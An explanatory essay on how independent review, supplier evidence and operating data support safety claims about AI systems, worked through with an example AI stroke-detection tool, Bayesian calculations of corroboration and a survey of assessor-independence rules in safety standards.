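# Independent review, supplier evidence and operating data as support for safety claims about AI systems

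## What an assurance case is and what counts as corroboration

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and companies now write them for railways, air traffic control, medical devices and, increasingly, AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a regulator sets the safety goal, and the developer or operator, who knows the technology better, works out how to meet it and argues that it has done so. This suits fast-changing industries, where detailed rules would soon be out of date, but it also means that the party making the argument usually wants to conclude that the system is safe.

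Much of the evidence in an assurance case comes from the supplier, the organisation that made the system. A hospital, carmaker or power company that wants further evidence can use an assessor who did not build the system, tests run by someone else, or records from systems already in service. These sources strengthen the case only to the extent that their evidence would have been different if the claim were false.

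### A stroke tool, from claim to evidence

Suppose a hospital wants to buy an AI tool that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks a blood vessel. A smaller number happen when a vessel bursts and bleeds into the brain, and a clot-dissolving drug would harm those patients. The tool looks for both kinds of stroke, but this example is only about bleeds.

The claim is that the tool flags at least nine in ten of the hospital's emergency head scans that show bleeding, and the hospital wants to know whether it is true. The supplier's evidence is a test on 1,000 archived scans with bleeding, of which the tool flagged 950 (the figures are invented for illustration). The argument connecting the two is that the archived scans resemble the hospital's, the doctors who labelled them were right, and the tested version is the one on sale, so a similar rate should hold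 at the hospital.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these three parts: a claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects them. A buyer should examine the argument most closely, because every premise in it is a further claim that can be false even when the figure of 950 is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, separate the "measured" claim (the tool flagged 950 of these 1,000 scans) from the "useful" one (it will flag nine in ten here), and want an explicit theory to justify the step between them. They also want authors to write doubts into the case as separate claims, called defeaters. A defeater for the stroke tool might be "the archive holds too few of the small, thin bleeds that doctors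 tend to miss," which the author must then refute or accept as a remaining risk.

A full case for the tool would cover more, including false alarms, scans that the software cannot process, and what radiologists do when no flag appears. The radiologists' response matters because a safety claim holds only for a given use in a given place, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. A tool that is safe when a radiologist reads every scan promptly may be unsafe in a hospital that lets unflagged scans wait. NICE, which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on what to use, applied the same principle in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024). It allowed three products to be used while more evidence was gathered, but only with review by a healthcare professional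 and with existing reporting procedures left in place.

### What each party knows and stands to gain

The supplier knows the most about the system because it has the training data, the versions it rejected and the results of tests that went badly. It also gains most directly from approval, through licence fees that NICE listed at roughly £15,000 to £45,000 a year for a single centre.

The hospital is the operator, the organisation that uses the tool and answers for its safety there. It knows its patients, scanners and staffing, but knows little about how the supplier built the product. It gains if patients get treatment sooner, and has to explain itself to their families if they don't. After signing the contract, it also has some reason to avoid finding out that it chose badly.

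An assessor judges the case but did not build the tool or write the argument. Assessors can compare one supplier's case with others they have seen, but they often see only what the supplier submits, and the supplier may be paying them. The regulator decides whether the product may go on sale. It risks blame for approving a harmful product and, less visibly, for delaying a useful one.

In England, how much of a manufacturer's safety argument a hospital sees depends partly on whether the software belongs to a wider health IT system. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that under one NHS standard, DCB0129, the manufacturer of a health IT system must give the hospital its clinical safety case report. Under a companion standard, DCB0160, the hospital must assess the risks of using the system locally. Neither standard applies to standalone medical software, whose manufacturer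 may keep its risk file private and need disclose only the risks that remain. A hospital could therefore receive a full safety argument for a stroke tool inside its IT system but only a few lines in a manual for a standalone one.

Even where the two standards apply, they leave gaps. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that they do not adequately address AI, and the manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in its 2025 focus groups consistently called the compliance mechanisms insufficient. The manufacturer itself appoints the clinical safety officer that DCB0129 requires. These gaps do not make a supplier's safety case false, but they do mean that a weak one can go a long time before anyone with a reason to object reads it closely. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, accept that they can become a paperwork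 exercise, as the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft pointed out. They also accept that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation.

### Why AI adds to the need for outside support

With conventional software, engineers write down what the program should do and then check that it does. Paterson and colleagues write that with machine learning, data sets take the place of the detailed specification. The tool's working definition of a bleed is therefore whatever results from its training.

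*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on the same head scans at a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. One product placed 110 false marks, 85 of them on a single normal feature, the fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain and the veins beside it. No buyer would have found this pattern in a specification, and it emerged only when the product was tested on scans.

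Testing covers only some of the conditions of use, though, because nobody can assemble every possible scan. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random testing and similar methods, which treat the system as a sealed box, deliver "very low confidence". They are applying the standard for flight control, where engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A stroke tool used alongside a radiologist needs far less than that, so their verdict is too harsh for this case, but incomplete testing is still a problem. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy for Intracranial Large- and Medium-Vessel Occlusion* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) reports that a commercial tool for blocked vessels gave valid output for 2,804 of 3,031 scans. The detection rate of 81.7% excludes the other 227, and a hospital still has to assess those patients.

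A product can also change after it has been tested. Lee and colleagues worry about applications built on another company's language model, which that company may alter without notice. Stroke software is more predictable. Manufacturers told NICE that their algorithms stay fixed in clinical use and that each new version goes through regulatory approval before release. Even so, each release raises the question of whether tests of the previous version still apply.

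Buyers often cannot look inside the model to settle such doubts, and sometimes cannot find out whose model did badly. Two of the three suppliers in the Stockholm comparison, the two whose products did worst, asked for anonymity on grounds of commercial confidentiality.

### Repeating, checking and corroborating

Suppose the hospital sees the figure of 950 in 1,000 in the supplier's brochure, the safety case report and a colleague's business plan. All three are still reporting one test. Real findings are repeated in the same way. NHS England's *Life changing AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025) reports that the share of stroke patients who had a clot removed mechanically (thrombectomy) doubled from 2.3% to 4.6% at hospitals that took part in an evaluation of AI software. The figures come from a single study by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence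 imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, so the two documents report the same finding.

Running the supplier's test again on the same scans is a little better, because it would expose a miscount or an invented result. But if the archive holds too few difficult bleeds, the second run will give the same inflated score as the first.

Checking means examining how the evidence was produced. NICE had an outside group do this for 13 stroke products. The group found no eligible published evidence for nine of them, and all 15 accuracy studies it found tested the software alone, although hospitals would use it with a clinician. Such a check can justifiably lower confidence, or restore it by resolving a suspected fault, but it adds no new scans to the evidence. A gap in the evidence also doesn't show that a product is bad. Aidoc's software was among the nine, and two years later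 it performed best in Stockholm.

Corroboration is support from another source that does not share the first source's errors. The Stockholm test comes close to this. Järlevi and colleagues began with every emergency head scan at one hospital over five months, excluded some on stated grounds, and kept 3,902, of which 176 showed bleeding inside the skull (from injuries as well as strokes). The three products tested, all with European and American clearance, found 61%, 64% and 90% of the bleeds. Because the suppliers did not choose the scans, a lucky or careless choice of archive on their part could not have affected these results.

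The separation was incomplete. The hospital sent the scans to the suppliers and collected the outputs, so it relied on the suppliers to run the ordinary product. The researchers rechecked only the 385 scans that a radiologist or one of the tools had marked as positive or doubtful, so if both radiologists and all three tools missed a bleed, the study counted that scan as clear. Treating unmarked scans as clear is a shared assumption, a premise on which two pieces of evidence both rest. If it is false, both pieces of evidence are misleading.

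### Would it have come out differently?

Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much a piece of evidence adds to prior belief in a claim, and whether it would support the opposite claim as well. The likelihood ratio measures this as how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Even without numbers, asking these questions separates the stronger evidence for the stroke tool from the weaker quite clearly.

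An independent assessor who reads only the supplier's summary will see "950 of 1,000" whether or not the archive resembles the hospital's patients, so their approval is weak evidence for the nine-in-ten claim. The approval is stronger evidence if the assessor also asks for the make-up of the archive and would refuse approval if it were unsuitable.

Even a very large set of operating data can fail to address the claim it is meant to support. Nagaratnam and colleagues used England's national stroke audit, with 452,952 patients at 107 hospitals. Thrombectomy rates doubled at the 26 hospitals in the evaluation, but they also rose at the other 81, from 1.6% to 2.6%. The larger rise at the 26 is decent evidence that introducing the software helped more patients get the operation. It is not conclusive, because hospitals were not assigned at random and 69% of the comparison hospitals also had AI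 software by the end, which probably made the difference between the groups less clear. Four of the authors work for the supplier, though others did the analysis and the audit data did not come from the company.

The same data are nearly useless as support for a claim about missed strokes. The researchers counted treatments, and the software does more than spot strokes. It also lets doctors at different hospitals view a scan together quickly, which NICE thought could be a key source of benefit. A tool that was mediocre at spotting strokes might therefore have produced much the same rise in treatments.

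The Stockholm test gives a hospital that requires a product to find nine bleeds in ten strong grounds to reject two of the products, but only moderate grounds to accept the third. The two weaker products scored near 60%, which would have been almost impossible on these scans if they found nine bleeds in ten. The third product's score of 90.3% is less decisive. With 176 bleeds in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from 85.0% to 94.3%, so a product whose true rate was 87% could easily have scored as high.

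It may also be insisting on the wrong thing. A radiologist reads every scan anyway, so what matters to patients is whether the tool catches bleeds that the radiologist misses. NICE could draw no conclusion about this in 2024. In Stockholm, the first radiologist to read the scans missed 24 bleeds. The best tool caught 17 of them, and the two weaker tools caught three each. Järlevi and colleagues plan to put the best tool into routine use. They expect it to do somewhat worse there than in the study, partly because their calculation assumed that radiologists would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false one. They intend to measure the difference.

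## When a second piece of evidence adds confidence

If a hospital already has a supplier's test result, the confidence that a second result adds depends as much on how the two results are connected as on how good each one is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the amount.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Then:

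odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Evidence that is ten times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false has a likelihood ratio of 10, and it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by ten. Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however much work went into producing it.

### A supplier's test and a second check

Suppose the hospital initially gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that the stroke tool flags nine bleeds in ten. If the claim is true, the tool would pass the supplier's test with probability 0.95. If the claim is false, it would still pass with probability 0.20, perhaps because the archive holds too many easy scans. (These figures are invented.) The tool passes, and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so the odds rise from 1 to 4.75 and the probability rises to 4.75 / 5.75, or about 0.83.

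A second checker now runs a test of equal quality, and the tool passes again. If the two checks are independent, the hospital multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, which brings them to 22.6. The probability is then 0.96, so the remaining doubt has fallen from 17% to 4%.

The calculation requires the two tests to be independent only in the sense that, once we fix whether the claim is true, the result of one doesn't change the probability of the other's result. Their results will still tend to agree overall, because a good tool will usually pass both. But a mistaken pass on the first test must not make a mistaken pass on the second more likely. If both testers use archives with too few thin bleeds, the tests don't meet this condition.

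If the checker copies the supplier's verdict, a second pass is certain whether or not the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.83. More often, the hospital can't tell whether the checker did any real work. Suppose there is an even chance of copying. If the claim is true, the probability of a second pass is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.60. The ratio is 1.625, which raises the odds from 4.75 to 7.72 and the probability from 0.83 to 0.89, less than half the increase that an independent check would give.

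| Chance that the checker copied | Likelihood ratio of the second pass | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.75 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 3.41 | 0.94 |
| 25% | 2.41 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.63 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.83 |

An honest assessor who reads a supplier's report and finds no mistake in it may be repeating the supplier's verdict without knowing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) note in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that assessors review the developer's case and do not rebuild it, although they may commission separate analyses.

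If the second check had failed, the hospital would have learned much more. A failure has probability 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.80 if it is false, a ratio of one to sixteen, which lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.83 to 0.23. Suspicion of copying doesn't weaken this evidence, because a checker who contradicts the supplier can't have copied the supplier's result. A hospital that doubts its checker's independence should therefore give less weight to agreement, but not to disagreement.

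### Two-legged arguments

In practice, checks tend to share a few assumptions and differ in others, and engineers have long tried to exploit the differences. A two-legged argument supports one claim with two lines of reasoning, each with its own evidence and assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose safety case used such an argument for the software in its main protection system. In other cases, the two legs use the same evidence and differ only in which team of experts judges it.

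The argument for a second piece of evidence starts from the limits of the first. Suppose a statistical test would leave 10% doubt about a claim even if the test conditions matched real use perfectly, and there is a 10% chance that they did not. If we cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the conditions did not match, the total doubt is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.19, and confidence is 81%. More tests of the same kind can reduce the first source of doubt but not the second, so they can't raise confidence above 90%.

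A second leg of the same strength adds confidence to the extent that its assumption might hold when the first leg's assumption fails. Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously count two sound legs as no better than one, so the second leg helps only if the first leg's assumption is false. If r is the chance that both assumptions are false, the doubt is 0.1 × (1 − r) + r, where 0.1 is the doubt that remains when at least one assumption holds. When the two assumptions always fail together, r is 10% and confidence stays at 81%. Confidence rises to 85.5% when r is 5%, and to 89.1% when r is 1%, the value r would have if the assumptions were independent.

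Legs of different kinds can add more confidence. For example, a mathematical proof that the software contains no faults could replace the second test. The proof is conclusive unless the specification is wrong. The test alone gives 81% confidence. If the specification also has a 10% chance of being wrong, the proof alone gives 90%, and the two together give 98.1%, provided their assumptions are independent.

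After making the case for diversity, Bloomfield and Littlewood argue that this sort of independence is hard to believe. Engineers who find that their tests misrepresented real use have learned that they didn't understand the application very well, so they should also trust their specification less. Even members of a large, competitive profession can share errors. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study by Henrion and Fischhoff, who found that physicists had overstated the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants for more than a century, even though they repeated measurements and criticized each other's work.

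Bloomfield and Littlewood think engineers may be able to choose a second leg of a safety argument to avoid the known weaknesses of the first. They expect this to cost more, because an argument with fewer assumptions usually needs more evidence.

### When the legs share their doubts

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of one such pair: a testing leg and a verification leg, in which engineers prove that the software matches its specification. The claim is that the system fails less than once in 1,000 times when called upon. The model has six variables:

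- S, the system's true but unknown probability of failing on demand
- Z, whether the specification is correct
- O, whether the oracle is correct, the oracle being whatever decides if each test output is right
- T, whether testing showed any failures
- V, whether verification succeeded
- C, whether the assessor accepts the claim

For the stroke tool, the doctors' labels on the scans would be the oracle. The specification matters most, because an error in it makes a bad system more likely, can mislead the verifiers, and tends to occur together with an error in the oracle. Because of this last link, the testing and verification legs share an assumption, even though they look quite separate. The model uses pessimistic assumptions about mistakes. If the oracle is wrong, every test passes, and if the specification is wrong, verification always succeeds.

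Littlewood and Wright then calculate how much doubt remains after 4,602 tests with no failures and a successful verification. In one example, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt and the two together leave 4.5%, a reduction of nearly two thirds. This result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. The example assumes a 35% chance that the specification is wrong, a 50% chance that the oracle is wrong, and a 10% chance that both are wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of both being wrong would be 17.5%, and the same formula would give 6.9% doubt for the two legs together. If that chance were 25%, so that the errors tended to coincide, the remaining doubt would be 9.1%.

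In another example, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Testing alone leaves 7.4% doubt, and adding a successful verification reduces this only to 6.2%. The verification could be expensive to produce and still hardly change the decision.

A second piece of evidence can also lower confidence. In a third example, the assessor begins 80% confident in the claim. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without failure alone would raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so an assessor who already had the test results would become less confident on learning that verification had succeeded.

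This happens because the assessor was almost certain beforehand that the specification was right, but gave the software less than a 1% chance of being perfect. Imperfect software almost never passes verification against a correct specification, so a pass is surprising, and a faulty specification would explain it. The pass therefore raises the probability of a faulty specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. If the specification is faulty, the oracle almost certainly is too, and the 10,006 tests without a recorded failure then provide no support for the safety claim.

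Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs like these, and take no position on whether such reversals happen in practice. With more ordinary inputs, the second leg lowered confidence only slightly, and only when errors in the specification and the oracle were very strongly linked. A buyer has more reason to worry about the second example, where favourable evidence from another source adds very little confidence, because that example doesn't depend on unusual beliefs.

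### When everyone agrees

A long run of clean tests could mean either that the system is good or that the tests can't detect its failures. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out what this means for unanimous evidence, using a police identity parade as one example.

Gunn and colleagues model an identity parade in which witnesses take turns looking at six people, one of whom is the suspect. The suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. In a fair parade, each witness picks a guilty suspect with probability 0.52 and an innocent one with probability 0.133, rates taken from an experiment with a staged crime. The model also includes a 1% chance that the parade is biased, for instance because only the suspect fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness picks the suspect with probability 0.9, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

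Suppose three witnesses all pick the suspect. The probability of this is:

- if the suspect is guilty, 0.99 × 0.52³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.1465
- if the suspect is innocent, 0.99 × 0.133³ + 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.0096

The probability of guilt is therefore 0.1465 / (0.1465 + 0.0096), or 94%. This is the highest it ever gets. The same calculation for other numbers of witnesses gives:

| Witnesses, all picking the suspect | Guilt, if the parade is certainly fair | Guilt, with a 1% chance of bias |
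|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |

Honest witnesses in a fair parade recognise a guilty person only about half the time, so ten correct identifications in a row would be very unlikely, whereas a biased parade could easily produce them. By the tenth witness, the agreement is mainly evidence that the parade is biased, and identifications from a biased parade are not evidence of guilt. On the same figures, the probability of guilt would be 97% if only eight of the ten witnesses picked the suspect, so some disagreement would help the prosecution.

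Confidence falls so sharply here because the witnesses are unreliable. Accurate checks agree often enough that a run of passes isn't suspicious. A good tool passes the hospital's tests from earlier 95% of the time. If there is also a 1% chance of a common fault that makes every test pass, confidence peaks at 98.7% after five passes and is still 98.4% after ten. For tests like these, the main effect of the common fault is to cap confidence at a level that more checks of the same kind can't exceed.

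Cryptography provides an example of such a ceiling. Programs test whether a large number is prime by repeating a check until the theoretical chance of error is about 1 in 10³⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that, on a computer without error-correcting memory, there is a roughly 1 in 4 trillion chance each month that a stray memory fault will make the program accept every number, and repeating the check doesn't reduce that chance.

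The model makes the simplifying assumptions that a parade is either fair for all the witnesses or biased for all of them, and that a biased parade carries no information. If guilty suspects still attracted slightly more picks than innocent ones in a biased parade, confidence would fall at first and then recover as more witnesses identified the suspect. Even so, the model gives a buyer a reason to ask what else could explain uniformly favourable reports on a product.

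### Formulas for different degrees of dependence

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives simple formulas for calculating confidence in a whole assurance case. The assessor works upwards from the evidence, giving each claim a probability of being true. At each step, the assessor picks a formula that suits how the supporting claims relate to one another.

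An assessor can treat doubt about a claim as a collection of concerns, each a specific way the claim could be false. Testing removes some concerns, and analyzing the program code without running it may remove others. Suppose testing alone gives 95% confidence and code analysis alone gives 90%. If the two are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts, 5% and 10%, to get 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If code analysis removes only concerns that testing has already removed, confidence stays at 95%.

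The choice of formula matters most when the individual sources are weak. Two sources that each give 49% confidence give 49% together if they overlap completely, 74% if they are independent, and 98% if they remove entirely different concerns. Bloomfield and Rushby also take three supporting claims, with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and run them through each formula:

| How the three claims relate | Confidence in the main claim |
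|---|---|
| All three must be true, and nothing is known about how their errors are linked | 0.55 |
| All three must be true, and they are independent | 0.61 |
| All three must be true, and each makes the next more likely | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the concerns (50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
| All address the same concerns and overlap completely | 0.90 |
| All address the same concerns independently | 0.997 |

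The six figures estimate different quantities. The first three rows apply to a chain in which every part must work, and the last two apply to several lines of support for one conclusion. An assessor who mistakes one structure for another, or overlapping sources for independent ones, will get a very different answer from the same inputs. When assessors don't know how strongly the sources are linked, Bloomfield and Rushby advise them to try the alternatives and investigate further if the difference matters.

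The method penalizes doubt about independence too heavily. If the assessor is only 90% sure that testing and code analysis are independent enough, the method multiplies 99.5% by 0.9 to get about 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. But the test result would still hold if the two methods turned out to overlap. Weighing both possibilities, as in the copying example, gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

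The other feature causes an error in the opposite direction. Multiplying doubts counts the assessor's initial belief twice, because each source's figure already includes it. For the hospital's two tests the effect is small: multiplying doubts gives 97% and Bayes' rule gives 96%. But if the assessor starts at 80% and each source alone would raise this to 95%, Bayes' rule leaves 1.1% doubt, while multiplying doubts leaves only 0.25%.

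For more complex cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a network model like Littlewood and Wright's. Their example shows that checking an assumption can add as much confidence as finding another source. In it, a correct system passes its tests 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 3. The main weakness is the oracle. If the engineers first confirm that the specification is clear enough to derive good tests from, the figures for the same tests become 99.5% and 13%, and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

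### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Many safety engineers distrust this kind of arithmetic. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 numerical methods on behalf of NASA and, for nine of them, found examples that gave implausible results. They stayed close to examples published by the methods' inventors, which made it harder to accuse them of misusing the methods.

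In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system has 21 hazards, and the evidence about one of them turns out to be very bad. Under a method by Ayoub and colleagues, the overall safety score falls only from 0.80 to 0.77, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighs the bad. When Graydon and Holloway merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. In another example, they cut confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%. Under a method by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89% to 86%.

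Graydon and Holloway also object to the inputs. Nobody has reliable data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim, so the methods depend on expert judgement, and they found no good evidence that these judgements are accurate enough. Readers may then trust a precise-looking result more than an openly qualitative one that is no worse.

Defenders of quantified confidence propose a more modest use for it. In *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015) concede that quantification is controversial but argue that it helps to find the weak points of a large argument. The assessor varies each input in turn to see which ones affect confidence in the conclusion. Their method was among the 12 that Graydon and Holloway examined. Graydon and Holloway produced no counterexample to it, but only because the paper had no worked example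 that they could reproduce.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the counterexamples. In their approach, assessors first decide whether the argument is logically sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. An argument with very bad evidence about one hazard would fail at the first stage, so averaging could not hide the problem. They also multiply the calculated confidence by the confidence that the hazard list is complete. In the Zhao example, overall confidence is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and almost zero when confidence in the list is almost zero, which fits common sense.

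Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on the number of hazards is weaker. Graydon and Holloway pointed out that averaging two claims at 95% and 50% gives 72.5%, but dividing the first into ten claims, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, since assessors would have less confidence in each smaller claim. Their own formula offers a better defence because it weights each claim by its share of the risk. If the ten claims together carry the weight of the original, the result stays at 72.5%. The average rises only when the claims are weighted equally, so assessors should avoid equal weights unless the risks are equal.

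These replies address the strange results but not Graydon and Holloway's demand for proof. Graydon and Holloway want to know whether different people get similar figures from the same argument, whether different sound arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with low figures have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby test none of this, and say that the probabilities in their network example were "plucked from the air". Their initial check for soundness also depends on human judgement, so reviewers may disagree about the result. On present evidence, the arithmetic is useful for identifying which assumption a decision depends on, but a score above some threshold is a poor basis for approving a system.

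### Judging how far two sources depend on each other

Dependence can sometimes be measured. In the Stockholm comparison, people and tools examined the same scans, so the hospital could check whether they missed the same bleeds. The two weaker stroke tools each caught only three of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed. If their errors had been independent of the radiologist's, each should have caught about 15, given their overall detection rates. The bleeds that were hard for the radiologist were evidently hard for these tools too.

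An assurance case seldom includes a long record of how often its sources have made the same mistakes. It usually has one supplier, one assessor and perhaps one outside test. Bloomfield and Littlewood call putting values on such quantities a "huge difficulty", and they report similar trouble in estimating how often two separately designed systems will fail together, a problem engineers have studied for much longer. The hospital has to judge from indirect signs, such as whose scans the checker used, who labelled them, and whether the checker had seen the supplier's result.

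The more confidence the hospital needs, the better that judgement must be. In the copying example, two passes give 90% confidence if the chance of copying is below about 39%, and a hospital that knows its checker reasonably well could defend an estimate below that. For 95% confidence, the chance of copying must be below 5%.

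## What makes an assessor independent

The hospital in the copying example had to guess how likely its checker was to repeat the supplier's verdict. Safety rules try to reduce this guesswork by specifying how separate an assessor must be from the people who built the system. Most define this separation by organisation, requiring a different person, department or company. Such separation is easy to verify, but an assessor from another company can still miss a fault, fail to ask for the document that would reveal it, or have reasons to keep quiet about it.

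### What the rules require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a functional safety assessment, which is an evidence-based judgement of whether the system is as safe as it needs to be. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) distinguishes this from an audit, which checks that engineers followed their procedures. An assessor also asks whether the safety requirements were complete, so the result depends heavily on the assessor's competence.

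The standard calls for more independence where failure could do more harm. A 1997 draft (IEC, 1997) recommends at least an independent person where failure would cause minor injury, and an independent organisation where it would kill very many people. Between these extremes, where failure could kill one person or several, the draft gives two options and recommends the more independent assessor if the design is complex, new or unlike anything the company has built before. For the design of the electronics and software, the same levels of independence are assigned by safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. The 2010 edition's SIL table, reproduced in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, follows the same pattern. A neural network in a safety function would usually be both complex and new, so engineers who follow the standard should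 normally choose the more independent assessor.

The draft lets a firm use its own specialists as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the main development team. The engineering group ABB did this, according to its *Functional safety assessment* (2009). A central competence centre directed assessments at SIL 3, while at SIL 1 and 2 the assessor could come from the local engineering centre if they were outside the design team. ABB said it chose the less independent option at each level because its projects used familiar designs and certified components, and few builders of AI systems could say the same of theirs.

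ISO 26262, the standard for automotive electronics, has a finer scale. It sets four levels of independence for confirmation measures, which are the reviews, audits and assessments that check safety work. At I0 and I1, someone other than the author does the check. At I2 the checker comes from another team, and at I3 from another department or organisation. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a trade article, explains that the check is advisable at I0 and expected at I1, and that I3 requires separate management, resources and authority over release.

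Aviation standards set independence requirements for individual tasks. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and requires independence for 30 of them. For software whose failure would have only minor effects, it requires independence for 2 of 26. In verification, independence means that someone other than the developer of an item checks it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018) compared the car standard ISO 26262 with DO-254, the counterpart of DO-178C for airborne hardware. It found the two equal on independent checks of process, but found ISO 26262 weaker on verification, partly because it requires independence only for confirmation measures.

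Railways use an independent safety assessor. The IET, the British engineering institution that supports a working group of such assessors, defines the role as making a judgement separately from anyone who designs, develops or operates the system. The assessor judges whether the safety requirements are right for the planned use and whether the system meets them.

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, requires an independent assessor, who need not be external. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes the role as mainly an audit of whether the safety case is complete and traceable. Experts inside the development team do the deeper technical assessment. The independent assessor and the people with detailed technical knowledge are therefore different people, which works only if the assessor can tell when the experts' technical judgement is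 poor.

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a general standard for bodies that inspect products and processes, defines three types of inspection body. A type A body is a third party with no link to the design, manufacture, supply, use or maintenance of the items it inspects. A type B body is a separate part of an organisation involved in those activities, and inspects only for that organisation. A type C body is also part of such an organisation but may inspect for others, provided that the organisation separates responsibility for inspection from responsibility for its other activities.

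| Rule | Separation required | May the maker employ the assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Independent person, department or organisation, by severity of harm or SIL | Yes, if management and resources are separate enough |
| ISO 26262 | I0 and I1: another person; I2: another team; I3: another department or organisation | Yes |
| Rail safety assessor (British guidance) | Separate from design, development and operating staff, with more independence for more critical changes | Sometimes, for less critical changes |
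| DO-178C | Someone other than the developer of the item, for the listed objectives | Yes |
| UL 4600 | No part in the engineering, and a separate management chain | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Type A: third party; type B: in-house, for the parent only; type C: in-house, may serve others | Not for type A |

Even at their strictest, most of these rules allow the maker to employ the assessor. A buyer who reads "independently assessed" in a brochure should therefore ask which rule the assessor followed and at which level. Suppliers also misunderstand these rules. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) reports that many organisations learn late in a project that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may not be acceptable at SIL 3. Intertek sells independent assessments and benefits from such warnings, but the scale in the standard supports this one.

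### What organisational distance leaves out

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and the main technical contributor to UL 4600, proposes a different definition in *Independence and Safety*. He calls a review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome" beyond the duty to use sound professional judgement. The definition doesn't mention departments or companies. It includes competence because a company that wants approval can choose a reviewer who won't understand the problem.

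Koopman objects that the ISO 26262 levels assume a traditional car company with sensible senior managers. He imagines an assessor who reports to a head of engineering whose bonus depends on launching on time and who threatens to dismiss anyone who refuses to sign. Moving the assessor to another department removes that manager's control but not other pressures. The chief executive may need the launch to secure the next round of investment, and the assessor may hold stock options worth millions of dollars that a delay would make worthless. An I3 assessor could face both pressures.

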